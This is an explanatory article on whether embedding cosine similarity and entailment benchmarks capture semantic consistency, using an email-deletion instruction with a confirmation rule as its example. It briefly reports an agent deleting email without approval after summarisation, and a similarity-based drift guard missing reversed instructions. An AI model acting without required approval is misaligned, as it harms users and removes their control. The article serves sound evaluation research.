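# Embedding similarity and entailment benchmarks as measures of semantic consistency, and what they miss

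## What does it mean for two texts to be semantically consistent?

Semantic consistency is agreement in meaning between two texts. It matters when one text has to stand in for another, as a summary does for an article or a page of notes does for a long conversation. Researchers in natural language processing mostly assess it with two families of automatic measures. One family turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. The other uses a model to estimate whether one text follows from the other. Both yield a score, but whether a high score shows that two texts mean the same thing depends on what "the same" covers, because people use "consistent" for at least five different relations between texts.

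A small example will separate them. Suppose someone gives an AI assistant access to her inbox, along with this instruction:

> Suggest which emails I should delete. Newsletters from 2024 are candidates. Keep all invoices. Don't delete anything until I confirm.

The last sentence is a safety constraint: it limits how the assistant may go about the task. Now suppose a program rewrites the instruction, and the assistant works from the new version alone. It might get any of these:

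- (a) A paraphrase: "Propose emails for me to remove. The 2024 newsletters are possible choices, and every invoice stays. Wait for my go-ahead before you remove anything."
- (b) The rule dropped: "Suggest which emails I should delete. Newsletters from 2024 are candidates. Keep all invoices."
- (c) The rule reversed: "Suggest which emails I should delete. Newsletters from 2024 are candidates. Keep all invoices. Delete without waiting for me to confirm."
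- (d) The condition cut: "Suggest which emails I should delete. Keep all invoices. Delete the newsletters."

Version (d) takes a little explaining. It comes about in two steps. An earlier rewrite merged the newsletter sentence and the confirmation rule into "delete the newsletters once I confirm", and a later one cut the last three words. (The merge had already lost something, since the original rule protected all of the mail and the merged phrase protects only the newsletters.)

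In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an instruction very similar to the one in this example. After a summary replaced the conversation, the agent deleted email without approval in 30 of 100 sessions.

### Topic and similarity

Sharing a topic is the weakest of the five relations. All four versions are about deleting email, but so is "Delete everything in my inbox."

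Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017), in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*, describe the standard task for graded similarity, semantic textual similarity (STS). A system predicts how close in meaning human raters judge two sentences to be, from 0 for no overlap to 5 for equivalence. They distinguish similarity from relatedness, since "night" and "day" are highly related but not very similar. Two sentences that share only a topic get a 1, such as one about a woman playing the violin and one about a young lady who enjoys listening to the guitar. Sentences that also share some details get a 2, such as one about birds flying out of a nest and one about birds flying into it.

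The boundary between a 4 and a 3 matters most for the inbox example. A pair gets a 4 if only unimportant details differ, and a 3 if important information differs or is missing. So the grade for the dropped confirmation rule (b) depends on whether the rater thinks the rule is important. A rater who focuses on the gist (old newsletters can go, invoices stay) might give it a 4. The owner of the inbox would presumably give it a 3, though even that is not a low grade.

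### Entailment, and three relations built on it

The remaining relations are equivalence, support and coverage, and all of them rest on entailment. In natural language inference (NLI), a person or a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, which is labeled "neutral". The standard for entailment is looser than logical proof. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues) uses the usual definition, that a premise entails a hypothesis if a human reading the premise would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. Readers may draw on background knowledge, but a hypothesis that is true whatever the premise contains does not count as entailed.

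Entailment has a direction. In one of their examples, a news sentence mentions "seven-time Tour de France winner Lance Armstrong", which entails that Armstrong is a Tour de France winner. The reverse entailment fails because the shorter sentence doesn't include the number of wins.

Entailment is awkward to apply to instructions, because an instruction is neither true nor false. A simple fix is to restate each instruction as a claim about what the assistant must do. For example, "Don't delete anything until I confirm" becomes "The assistant must not delete anything until the user confirms", which another text may or may not entail.

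We can test entailment between a source and its summary in two directions. Forward entailment takes the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. If it holds, the source supports the summary. Reverse entailment takes the summary as the premise and a statement from the source as the hypothesis, to test whether the summary preserves that statement. Two texts are equivalent if each entails the other.

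MacCartney and Manning, in *An extended model of natural logic*, draw these distinctions for single words as well as sentences. "Couch" and "sofa" are equivalent, while "crow" entails "bird" but "bird" does not entail "crow". They list seven basic relations and point out that the usual three labels put both equivalence and one-way entailment under "entailment". In the inbox example, the paraphrase (a) and the dropped rule (b) therefore get the same label when we test whether the original entails each of them, because every sentence left in (b) was in the original.

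MacCartney and Manning assume by default that a text still entails what remains after part of it is deleted. Removing a modifier usually gives a weaker claim that is still true, because a red car is a car, and so is a car which has been parked outside since last week. But removing the negation from "didn't sleep" reverses the claim, and some modifiers are also exceptions: a former student is not a student, and an alleged spy may or may not be a spy.

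A condition on an instruction behaves like one of these exceptions, which is why version (d) differs from version (b). "The assistant is to delete the newsletters once the user confirms" does not entail "The assistant is to delete the newsletters", because the user may never confirm. In the past tense, however, the condition can be dropped, since "He deleted the newsletters once she confirmed" does entail "He deleted the newsletters".

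The test counts version (b) as supported because the hypothesis consists only of what the summary states, and (b) states nothing about approval. One could still object, with some reason, that (b) misleads. A reader who gets a list of rules with no mention of approval will probably assume that nobody has asked for approval, and the source contradicts that assumption.

### Support without coverage

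Most people who evaluate summaries call a summary "faithful" or "consistent" when the source supports it. *Averaging Bias* (2026) uses a typical working definition, under which a summary sentence is faithful only if the source directly supports, or trivially entails, every factual claim in it. The evaluator sees the source and one summary sentence at a time. Version (b) passes all three of these checks.

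Coverage concerns the other direction: how much of the source is still in the summary. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for it under the name of completeness:

completeness = (claims that the summary supports) / (claims extracted from the article)

If we split the inbox instruction into its four sentences, version (b), which drops the confirmation rule, keeps three of them and scores 0.75. But the score depends on how the text is divided into claims. Language models produced quite different lists for the same articles, with Gemma-27b averaging about 14 claims and GPT-4o about 22. According to the paper, a list of fewer, broader claims may raise the score of the same summary. A finer list can also raise it. If we split the inbox instruction into eight small claims and the confirmation rule is still only one of them, the same version (b) scores 0.875.

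The formula also gives every claim the same weight, so losing the confirmation rule counts as much as losing the line about newsletters. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, avoid the average by asking about one designated fact at a time, but they don't specify who designates it. They also explain that omissions are hard to catch because, unlike false claims, they leave nothing in the summary for a checker to examine.

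Summaries of ordinary documents can also be supported by the source without covering the claims in a reference summary. In a financial example from *LOOMSUM* (2026), three summarisation methods selected mostly statements about monetary policy and money markets. The source supported these statements, but all three methods omitted the four foreign-exchange claims that the reference summary focused on.

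### Would a reader act the same way?

A more practical test for instructions is whether one reader given the original and another given the new version do the same thing. Wang and colleagues define a side constraint in nearly these terms, as one whose removal leaves the main goal of the task intact but changes which behaviour is acceptable. A summary that omits a side constraint can therefore get the main goal entirely right and still lead to the wrong action.

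*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports a version of this test on AI agents. Each time a summary was about to replace recent history, the experimenters restored the same state of AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and let the agent continue from it twice, once with the raw history and once with the summary plus one retained turn. At the first step, the agent with the summary had 0.108 more blocked or failed actions on average, or roughly one extra for every nine runs. This measures disrupted work in general, not broken rules. Matching actions on one occasion also wouldn't prove that the rule survived, because a cautious assistant might ask before deleting anything even under version (b).

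The relations apply to the inbox as follows. The similarity grades are estimates based on the wording of the STS scale, not collected ratings.

| Version | Same topic | Similarity (0–5) | Equivalent | Source supports it | Coverage | Same action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Paraphrase | yes | 5 | yes | yes | 4 of 4 | yes |
| (b) Rule dropped | yes | 3 or 4 | no | yes | 3 of 4 | not reliably |
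| (c) Rule reversed | yes | 2 or 3 | no | no, contradicts | 3 of 4 | no |
| (d) Condition cut | yes | about 3 | no | no | 2 or 3 of 4 | no |

Version (b), which drops the rule, is the only faulty version that the source supports. Its coverage reflects the omission, but version (c), which reverses the rule and is arguably much worse, has the same coverage. The support test is needed to tell them apart. The coverage of version (d) depends on whether an order to delete the newsletters still expresses the idea that they are candidates, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

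### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, that a model assigns to a text so that related texts get nearby vectors. Cer and colleagues used a very simple kind to find sentence pairs worth rating: they took a ready-made vector of 50 numbers for each word and added up the vectors of all the words in the sentence. Newer models compute a vector for the whole text with a neural network, but the comparison afterwards is usually the same one, cosine similarity:

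cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors number by number and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

For example, let u = (4, 3) and v = (3, 4). Their dot product is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24 and each has length 5, so their cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Doubling v to (6, 8) leaves the cosine at 0.96, because the cosine depends only on direction. The dot product of u and w = (−3, 4) is −12 + 12 = 0, so their cosine is 0.

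Cosine similarity is symmetric, so swapping u and v doesn't change the score. The original instruction and version (b) therefore get the same cosine whether (b) is a summary that lost a rule or the original is an expansion that gained one. Entailment is directional, so it can at least be used to test whether (b) lost the rule.

### Why use automatic measures at all?

Automatic measures are inexpensive and repeatable, and they need no human reader. Cer and colleagues paid raters $1 per batch of 20 sentence pairs and collected five ratings per pair, or about 25 cents a pair, for English sentences that averaged fewer than nine words. Summaries cost far more to rate because the rater has to read the source. *SUMMAC* reports that summary datasets usually collect three judgements per summary, although some work found that high agreement takes as many as eight annotators.

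Human ratings also depend on who does the rating. For *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) asked both experts and crowd workers to rate summaries of news articles. For two summaries of a story about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, one sound and one garbled, the experts' average scores for consistency were 5.0 and 2.0, while the crowd workers' were 3.8 and 3.4. An embedding model will give the same pair of texts the same score every time, but that score may still be wrong.

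Researchers check a measure of semantic consistency by comparing its scores with human judgements, using a rank correlation, most commonly Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau. A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items. It is 1 if the measure and the raters put the texts in the same order, near 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

AUROC suits detectors, which have to tell faulty texts from sound ones. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen faulty case above a randomly chosen sound one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Karkehabadi and colleagues, for instance, treated omissions as the faults to detect and measured an AUROC of 0.640 for an entailment model that checked single facts.

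Both statistics depend on which relation the human raters were judging. The SummEval experts rated consistency (factual agreement with the source) separately from relevance (the choice of important content). ROUGE-3, which counts three-word sequences shared with human-written summaries, had a Kendall's tau of 0.71 with the consistency ratings but only 0.35 with the relevance ratings.

The same issue arises with embeddings in *Focus On Facts* (2026). On 1,600 of the SummEval summaries, the cosine between source and summary had a Spearman correlation with expert consistency ratings of 0.21 for an ordinary embedding model and 0.02 for a model trained to reward near-complete retention of facts. According to the paper, the second model may give faithful summaries lower scores for leaving things out. If so, it was measuring something like coverage while the experts rated whether the source supported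 the summary, and the 0.02 correlation is poor evidence about how well the model would detect a missing rule.

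## What do semantic similarity benchmarks measure?

A semantic similarity benchmark is a set of sentence pairs that people have rated for closeness in meaning. A model scores well if it ranks the pairs in much the same order as the raters did. Most benchmarks in use today go back to a competition held every year from 2012 to 2017 at SemEval, a series of workshops where research teams test their systems on a shared task.

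### Where the sentence pairs came from

Two sentences picked at random are almost never related, so *SemEval-2012 Task 6* (Agirre, Cer and colleagues, 2012) reused material from similar tasks: news sentences from a paraphrase collection, one-sentence descriptions of short videos, machine translations paired with human translations, and dictionary definitions.

The first STS dataset left out pairs from entailment datasets. Its creators considered including them, but the second sentence was typically much shorter than the first, and they didn't want to bias the task. In one such pair, the longer sentence reports that a newspaper had named a journalist kidnapped in Iraq as the freelancer Jill Carroll, and the shorter one is "Jill Carroll was abducted in Iraq." Leaving these pairs out was reasonable for a test of graded equivalence. But a summary is also a short text that follows from a longer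 one and omits part of it, so the dataset excluded the most obvious supply of pairs that resemble a text and its summary.

Later editions added headlines, image captions, forum posts and students' answers. The average length of the English sentences ranged from 8.7 words in 2017 to 13.8 in 2016. Cer and colleagues selected 8,628 English pairs from all six years to form the STS Benchmark, often shortened to STS-B. Half of the pairs come from news, 38% from captions and the rest from forums. Crowd workers supplied nearly all the English ratings, and each pair's official grade is the average of its ratings. In 2012, workers spent about 23 seconds on each pair.

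SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge) has about 10,000 pairs and came out of a separate SemEval task, which Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues (2014) describe in *SemEval-2014 Task 1*. Its makers altered image and video captions to introduce particular linguistic phenomena, such as negation, so many pairs differ in only one respect, as *A Dynamic, Interpreted CheckList for Meaning-oriented NLG Metric Evaluation* (2022) points out. The ratings are less useful for studying a single missing clause than this design suggests, because they measure relatedness, from 1 for "completely unrelated" to 5 for "very related", and two sentences that contradict each other can be very related. Each pair got ten ratings, but according to *Learning semantic sentence representations from visually grounded language without lexical knowledge* (2019), the raters saw only examples, with no description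 of what each grade meant.

The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB; Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022) combines these datasets with many others, for a total of 58 datasets covering eight kinds of task, including search, clustering and STS. Ten of the English datasets are for STS. *Pooling And Attention* (2024) lists eight of them: the SemEval sets from 2012 to 2016, the STS Benchmark, SICK, and BIOSSES, a set of 100 sentence pairs from biomedical papers. A model's "STS score" on a leaderboard is usually an average over a collection like this one.

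### The 0 to 5 rubric

The SemEval raters used a written definition of each grade. The examples below are from Cer and colleagues. The second column shows each grade divided by five, as in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025).

| Grade | On a 0–1 scale | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | Completely equivalent | "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin" |
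| 4 | 0.8 | Mostly equivalent; unimportant details differ | "Two boys on a couch are playing video games" and "Two boys are playing a video game" |
| 3 | 0.6 | Roughly equivalent; important information differs or is missing | "John said he is considered a witness but not a suspect" and "'He is not a suspect anymore,' John said" |
| 2 | 0.4 | Not equivalent, but some details are shared | "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" |
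| 1 | 0.2 | Not equivalent, but on the same topic | "The woman is playing the violin" and "The young lady enjoys listening to the guitar" |
| 0 | 0.0 | Completely dissimilar | "The black dog is running through the snow" and "A race car driver is driving his car through the mud" |

In the example for grade 4, the second sentence leaves out the couch. Raters had to decide from two isolated sentences whether a missing detail was important. In the 2017 test, they gave 4.0 to the pair "The man is in a deserted field" and "The man is outside in the field". They evidently thought "deserted" was unimportant, though it could matter to someone looking for witnesses.

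A model that reproduced the human grades perfectly could give 0.6 on the 0 to 1 scale, or even 0.8, to a summary of the inbox instruction that drops the confirmation rule, even though an assistant working from that summary may delete the mail. Reversing a detail doesn't necessarily lower the grade further. Raters gave an average of 3.0 to a pair of sentences in which one describes a girl in water "without goggles or a swimming cap" and the other describes a girl in water with both.

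For the Spanish data of 2014 and 2015, the organisers merged grades 3 and 4, so important and unimportant differences received the same grade.

### From ratings to a score

The SemEval competitions compared systems with raters by Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points come to a straight line when we plot one set of scores against the other. Work on embeddings now mostly uses Spearman's rank correlation between the cosines and the human grades, because, as *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) explains, it measures the rankings and not the actual scores. MTEB does the same, and *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) still reports STS results this way. *S-SimCSE* (2021) gives the definition:

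ρ = cov(rank X, rank Y) / (σ(rank X) · σ(rank Y))

Here X is the list of cosines, Y is the list of human grades, cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. If there are no ties, this works out to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between the two ranks of a pair.

Take five pairs from the 2017 test. The human grades below are real, and the cosines of the two models are made up.

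| Pair | Human grade (rank) | Model A (rank) | Model B (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cook preparing food; a cook making food | 5.0 (1) | 0.97 (1) | 0.98 (1) |
| A man in a deserted field; a man outside in the field | 4.0 (2) | 0.93 (2) | 0.66 (3) |
| A girl without goggles and cap; a girl with both | 3.0 (3) | 0.90 (3) | 0.71 (2) |
| A man carrying a canoe with a dog; a dog carrying a man in a canoe | 1.8 (4) | 0.86 (4) | 0.35 (4) |
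| Children watching a movie; picture day for the boys | 0.2 (5) | 0.81 (5) | 0.06 (5) |

Model A ranks every pair correctly, so each d is 0 and ρ = 1. Model B swaps the second and third pairs, so Σd² = 1 + 1 = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Model A gets a perfect score with five cosines all between 0.8 and 1. Model B gets a lower score, although its cosines are much closer to the human grades, which are 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.36 and 0.04 when divided by five.

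### Why the benchmark gives no threshold

Suppose someone uses Model A to check summaries and treats a cosine above 0.8 as "same meaning". All five pairs pass, including the children at the cinema and the boys on picture day. With Model B, the same rule passes only the two cooks. The perfect score can't be used to choose a better cut-off for Model A. That would require labelled examples, and the resulting cut-off would be of no use for Model B.

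Going back to Pearson correlation wouldn't help. If we replace every cosine x with 0.8 + 0.2x, all values from 0 to 1 move to between 0.8 and 1, and neither correlation changes.

Cao ran a group of recent embedding models on the STS Benchmark's training pairs. For pairs that people rated between 0 and 0.2 on a 0 to 1 scale, most models gave cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, while E5 models gave cosines between 0.6 and 1. Yet every model's cosines rose with the human ratings, and the benchmark's correlation score measures only how consistently they do so.

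Cao also reports scores for the headlines "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". The human rating is 0.96, and the cosine similarities from nine models range from 0.82 to 0.95. With a cut-off of 0.9, the pair would count as a paraphrase under three of the models but not under the other six.

### How far the raters agree

Before they hired crowd workers, Agirre and colleagues rated 200 pairs themselves. The Pearson correlation between any two raters was 0.84 to 0.87, and each rater's correlation with the average of the others was 0.87 to 0.89. They report about 0.90 for the crowd, but they had first removed workers whose ratings correlated below 0.5 with their own.

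This is good agreement, but it is measured across the whole scale, and almost anyone can tell a paraphrase from two unrelated sentences. Raters could agree on those easy cases and still regularly split between a 3 and a 4 when one sentence drops a constraint. A single correlation doesn't show how often they split this way.

### Similar in what respect?

Some of the disagreement may have nothing to do with carelessness. Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *C-STS*, argue that similarity is ill-defined until somebody states the respect in which two sentences are to be similar. They describe an ordinary STS grade as a weighted average:

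similarity = w₁ · sim₁ + w₂ · sim₂ + … , where the weights add up to 1

Each simᵢ is the similarity in one respect, and each rater chooses the weights privately. For instance, the original inbox instruction and the version that dropped the confirmation rule match completely on which emails may go (similarity 1) and not at all on whether the user must approve (similarity 0). A rater who puts 90% of the weight on the emails arrives at 0.9, and one who weights the two equally arrives at 0.5. Neither has made a mistake. Averaging five raters' scores gives a steadier number but hides how each rater weighted the rule.

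Conditional STS addresses the ambiguity of similarity judgments by stating the respect in which two sentences are to be compared. Its dataset has 18,908 items, each with two image captions, a condition and a similarity grade from 1 to 5. One pair of captions describes a windsurfer and a surfer. The pair is graded 5 for "the base of the object", because both people stand on a similar board, and 1 for "the way the object is propelled", because one uses wind and the other uses waves.

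Embedding models did very badly at this. SimCSE-large, a strong model at the time, had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 on the STS Benchmark. On the conditional task, it received the condition along with each sentence, and without further training its correlation was 0.02. Training on the new data raised this to 0.475, and GPT-4's best result was 0.436. All of these models are old now, so the figures are weak evidence of what a current model could do. But they show that a model can score high on STS with almost no ability to compare two sentences in a respect that the user names.

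Some of the difficulty may come from the labels. Deshpande and colleagues measured annotator agreement on 100 items and found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, where 1 is the maximum and chance agreement is already discounted. In *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024) re-annotated the validation set and found discrepancies on 55% of the items, which they attributed to wrong labels, ill-defined conditions and an unclear task definition.

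A condition such as "whether deletion needs approval" would expose the missing rule in the inbox example, but whoever writes that condition has already worked out which rule to look for. Conditional STS doesn't supply a threshold either. *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (2026) notes that the benchmark's 1 to 5 scale has no principled boundary between similar and dissimilar. Conditional STS scores are also symmetric, like cosines.

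### Do STS scores predict usefulness?

The best argument for these benchmarks is that embeddings are mostly used for search and clustering, where the order of similarity scores matters more than their values. A search engine has to put the best match first, whether its cosine is 0.6 or 0.95. If STS scores predicted which models do these jobs well, the missing threshold would be a minor problem.

Muennighoff and colleagues' results for 31 models allow a rough check of whether STS scores predict performance on other tasks. Ranking the models by their average score on each task gives a Spearman correlation of 0.71 between STS and clustering, and 0.41 between STS and retrieval (finding relevant documents for a query). Models that are poor at STS are therefore usually poor at the other tasks too, but STS scores are less useful for choosing among good models. Among the 22 models with an STS score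 above 75 out of 100, the correlation with clustering falls to 0.28, and with retrieval it is −0.41. The sample is from 2022 and includes several sizes of the same model, so the exact values shouldn't carry much weight.

The training data may explain the negative sign. The top STS models, from the ST5 family, learned from sentence pairs labeled for entailment, whereas the GTR family learned from search queries and was better at retrieval. Search is also asymmetric, since it matches a short query to a long document, while the two sentences in an STS pair are interchangeable. A version of SimCSE scored 79.1 on STS but only 21.8 on retrieval, close to the 21.6 scored by GloVe, a much older method that averages word vectors.

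Two other MTEB tasks come closer to testing whether a summary matches its source. One is to decide whether two texts are duplicates or paraphrases. Muennighoff and colleagues note that this task is the most similar to STS, yet models rank quite differently on it. GTR-XL, the top model on this task, ranked only 16th on STS.

The other task is to grade machine-written summaries. A summary's grade is its highest cosine similarity to any of the human-written summaries, and MTEB correlates these grades with human ratings. The STS score rises from 61.9 for GloVe to 82.6 for ST5-XXL, the best STS model, but the summary score rises only from 28.9 to 30.1. This result comes from one dataset, and the task compares summaries with human-written references, not with the source text.

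### What a near-perfect score leaves untested

SimCSE's score of 0.88 on the STS Benchmark is about as high as the correlation between one 2012 organiser's ratings and the average of the others'. The comparison is loose because the sentence pairs and the type of correlation differ, but it suggests that STS models had roughly matched a single careful rater by 2023. A higher score would still not measure how well a model handles material that the benchmark doesn't contain.

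One gap in STS benchmarks is that they test only short texts. Muennighoff and colleagues classify every STS task in MTEB as a comparison of one sentence with another. The inbox instruction, at four sentences and 20 words, is already longer than the average sentence in any year's English STS data, and an agent's working history can be thousands of times longer.

The STS Benchmark draws its sentences from news, captions and forum posts, which mostly describe or discuss things. None of these genres consists of instructions that somebody will carry out, so a rater who compares two captions has no reason to think about what would happen if a reader acted on the shorter one.

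Some pairs do differ by only one omitted clause, as in the example of the boys on the couch, but badly misranking one of them barely lowers a model's score. The test part of the STS Benchmark has 1,379 pairs. Suppose a model ranks them all perfectly except for one pair with a dropped constraint, which it places 500 positions too high. That pair adds 500² to the sum of squared rank differences, and the 500 pairs it overtakes add 1 each. If there are no ties, the model's Spearman correlation is still 0.9994.

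A benchmark score can also hide a whole class of errors if the benchmark contains few examples of it. *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (Blagec, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that correlated with expert ratings at 0.82 on BIOSSES, yet gave negated sentences higher cosines than sentences that were similar in meaning. The researchers found this only because they had written a small set of contradictory pairs themselves.

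## Why does an embedding barely change when a constraint is removed or reversed?

An embedding model produces a vector of the same size for every text, whether the text has five words or five hundred. One short rule in a long text therefore shares the same few hundred or few thousand numbers with the rest of the text. How much the rule affects those numbers depends on how the model combines the words and on its training objective.

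### From tokens to one vector

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. A neural network then revises these vectors layer by layer, adding some information from other tokens to each one, so the vector for "delete" can be different after "don't". Pooling then turns the token vectors into a single vector. Mean pooling averages them, while last-token pooling keeps only the final token's vector, which can hold information from everything before it.

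Averaging token vectors dilutes the effect of a small edit. If a text has 100 tokens and an edit changes the vectors of only three, the average moves by 3% of the typical change in those three. *Focus On Facts* uses last-token pooling for this reason, but then the last token's vector has to hold every detail of the text, and training determines how much weight each detail gets.

### What contrastive training rewards

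Most embedding models learn by contrastive training. The training data consist of pairs that belong together, such as a question and its answer or a sentence and its paraphrase. For each text A, the model has to give its partner P a higher cosine than it gives a set of wrong candidates, which are mostly the other texts in the same training batch. A common loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

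loss = −log [ exp(s(A, P)/τ) / Σ exp(s(A, D)/τ) ]

Here s is cosine similarity, the sum runs over the partner and all the wrong candidates D, and τ is a small constant called the temperature. The loss is close to 0 when the partner's cosine similarity is well above that of every wrong candidate.

If τ is 0.05, the partner has a cosine of 0.83 with A, and 30 texts about other things each have a cosine of 0.20 with A, the loss is about 0.0001, which leaves almost nothing to improve. Adding one more wrong candidate, a copy of A with a single altered fact and a cosine of 0.99, raises the loss to about 3.2, and training will push the copy away from A.

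An ordinary training batch is unlikely to include a copy of a text with a constraint removed or reversed. The other texts are about other things, so a model can pick out the matching text by topic and vocabulary alone. Many developers add harder wrong candidates, but these only help with removed or reversed constraints if some of them contain such changes.

### One clause among many

A toy model gives an idea of how large the effect of one clause should be. Suppose the vector t of a text is the sum of N clause vectors, each of length 1, and any two of them have the same cosine a. (Averaging instead of adding would give the same results, because it changes only the length of t.) Let t′ be the sum without the last clause, u. Then

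‖t‖² = N + N(N − 1)a = N(1 + (N − 1)a)

‖t′‖² = (N − 1)(1 + (N − 2)a)

t · t′ = ‖t′‖² + u · t′ = (N − 1)(1 + (N − 2)a) + (N − 1)a = (N − 1)(1 + (N − 1)a)

If we square the dot product and divide by the two squared lengths, most of the factors cancel:

cos²(t, t′) = (N − 1)(1 + (N − 1)a) / (N(1 + (N − 2)a))

For a = 0 this is 1 − 1/N, and for a = 0.5 it is 1 − 1/N². The cosines are the square roots:

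| Clauses in the text | Cosine after dropping one, a = 0 | Cosine after dropping one, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.866 | 0.968 |
| 20 | 0.975 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.99995 |

The cosine is higher for a = 0.5 because the clauses share a common direction, and the remaining clauses still supply most of it after one is removed. The second column is probably more realistic, because clauses from one document share a topic and even dissimilar sentences mostly had cosines well above 0 in Cao's tests.

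We can treat a reversed clause the same way. Replace u by a vector v that has cosine b with u and still has cosine a with every other clause. The length of the sum stays the same, and

cos = 1 − (1 − b) / (N(1 + (N − 1)a))

A realistic value of b is high. When Cao negated the headline about polar bear DNA, its cosine with the original ranged from 0.93 to 0.97 across nine models. With b = 0.95 and a = 0, reversing one of four clauses gives a cosine of 0.988, while dropping it gives 0.866. The toy model therefore predicts that reversing the confirmation rule in the inbox instruction will change the embedding less than removing it.

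Real encoders differ from the toy model's plain sum because clauses vary in length and tokens affect each other's vectors. An encoder could therefore in principle learn to shift the whole vector in response to a prohibition. The toy model describes an encoder that hasn't learned to do this, and experiments are needed to tell whether real encoders have.

### Altered copies and faithful rewrites

In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) compare two edits to a 44-word sentence using SONAR, a sentence embedding model. The sentence begins by saying that additional funding may be available for a grant programme. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98. Both values are high, as we'd expect for a small edit to a long sentence, but in this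 one example the edit that reversed the meaning moved the vector less.

FOF-Bench, the dataset behind *Focus On Facts*, tests the same thing with 83,263 triplets based on short passages from Wikipedia, scientific abstracts, five-sentence stories and logic exercises. A language model wrote two new versions of each passage. One is a rewrite in a different style that should keep every fact. The other is a near-copy with one fact or logical relation changed, such as "beryllium" in place of "magnesium", a different number, or cause and effect swapped.

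In 99.58% of the 8,327 test triplets, an 80-million-parameter embedding model gave the altered copy a higher cosine with the original passage than it gave the faithful rewrite. Random guessing would have made this error half the time. The mean cosine was 0.992 for the altered copy and 0.827 for the rewrite.

The comparison is uneven, however, because the rewrites average 574 words, while the originals and the altered copies average 116. About a sixth of the rewrites were too long for the model, which cut off their endings. Some of the gap therefore reflects length and style. The altered copy scored 0.12 higher than the rewrite on average in the quarter of triplets with the least expanded rewrites, and 0.22 higher in the quarter with the most expanded ones. The experiment also covers only one small base model, and nobody checked the machine-written versions for accidental errors.

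Cao used a fairer pairing and got a very different result. Cao took sentence pairs from the STS Benchmark that people had rated at least 0.8 for similarity on a 0 to 1 scale, negated the first sentence of each pair with a rule-based tool, and checked whether the original sentence was closer to its paraphrase or to its negation. Averaged over eight embedding models, the paraphrase was closer in 77% of cases. For pairs rated 0.6 to 0.8, the negation was closer about half of the time.

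The right answer wins 0.42% of the time in one test and 77% in the other. The models and edits differ, but wording probably explains much of the gap. The sentences in an STS pair are similar in length and often share many words, whereas a FOF-Bench rewrite is about five times as long as the original and phrased differently throughout. If cosine similarity depends mostly on wording, the faithful version should do far worse in FOF-Bench.

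### Holding the wording fixed

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested this explanation. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but replace most of the words when they restate it faithfully. A simple measure of overlap is the number of words two texts share divided by the total number of distinct words across both. In Frias's material, natural reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original instruction, and full restatements about 0.06.

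When we compare texts like these, embeddings seem to do worse than chance at detecting reversals. Frias tested nine encoder configurations on two tasks, comparing ten reversals with ten restatements each time. In 13 of the 18 comparisons, every reversal had a higher cosine similarity to the original than every restatement did, which gives an AUROC of 0 for detecting the reversals.

Frias then tested four kinds of variant of each instruction, which kept or reversed the decision in close or distant wording. With overlap matched, the AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.815. The two best encoders separated reversals from closely worded paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. In 29 of 36 matched comparisons, reversing the decision moved the vector more than restating it did. Some encoders therefore respond to a reversal, but much more to wording, since all nine configurations separated close from distant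 wording almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.975 or higher.

The same confusion probably affects older results. In a small experiment by Blagec and colleagues, 13 negated pairs had mean cosines of 0.93 to 0.999, depending on the model, while 11 pairs that experts had rated highly similar had mean cosines of 0.57 to 0.97. Frias points out that the two groups were not matched for wording.

Matching shows what an encoder can represent, but real rewrites aren't matched. Frias also examined a "drift guard" from a working agent system, meant to raise an alarm when the cosine between an instruction and its rewrite falls below 0.60. It missed all 56 edits that changed the meaning, whose cosines ranged from 0.83 to 0.9997. One edit changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and its cosine was 0.96. A higher threshold wouldn't have solved the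 problem, because the faithful rewrites had cosines in much the same range.

The results for each kind of edit are more informative. An AUROC below 0.5 here means the damaging edits tended to have higher cosine similarities than the faithful rewrites.

| Edit | AUROC, first set | AUROC, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint deleted | 0.480 | 0.467 |
| Instruction negated | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Quantity or unit changed | 0.160 | 0.067 |
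| "Must" weakened to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |

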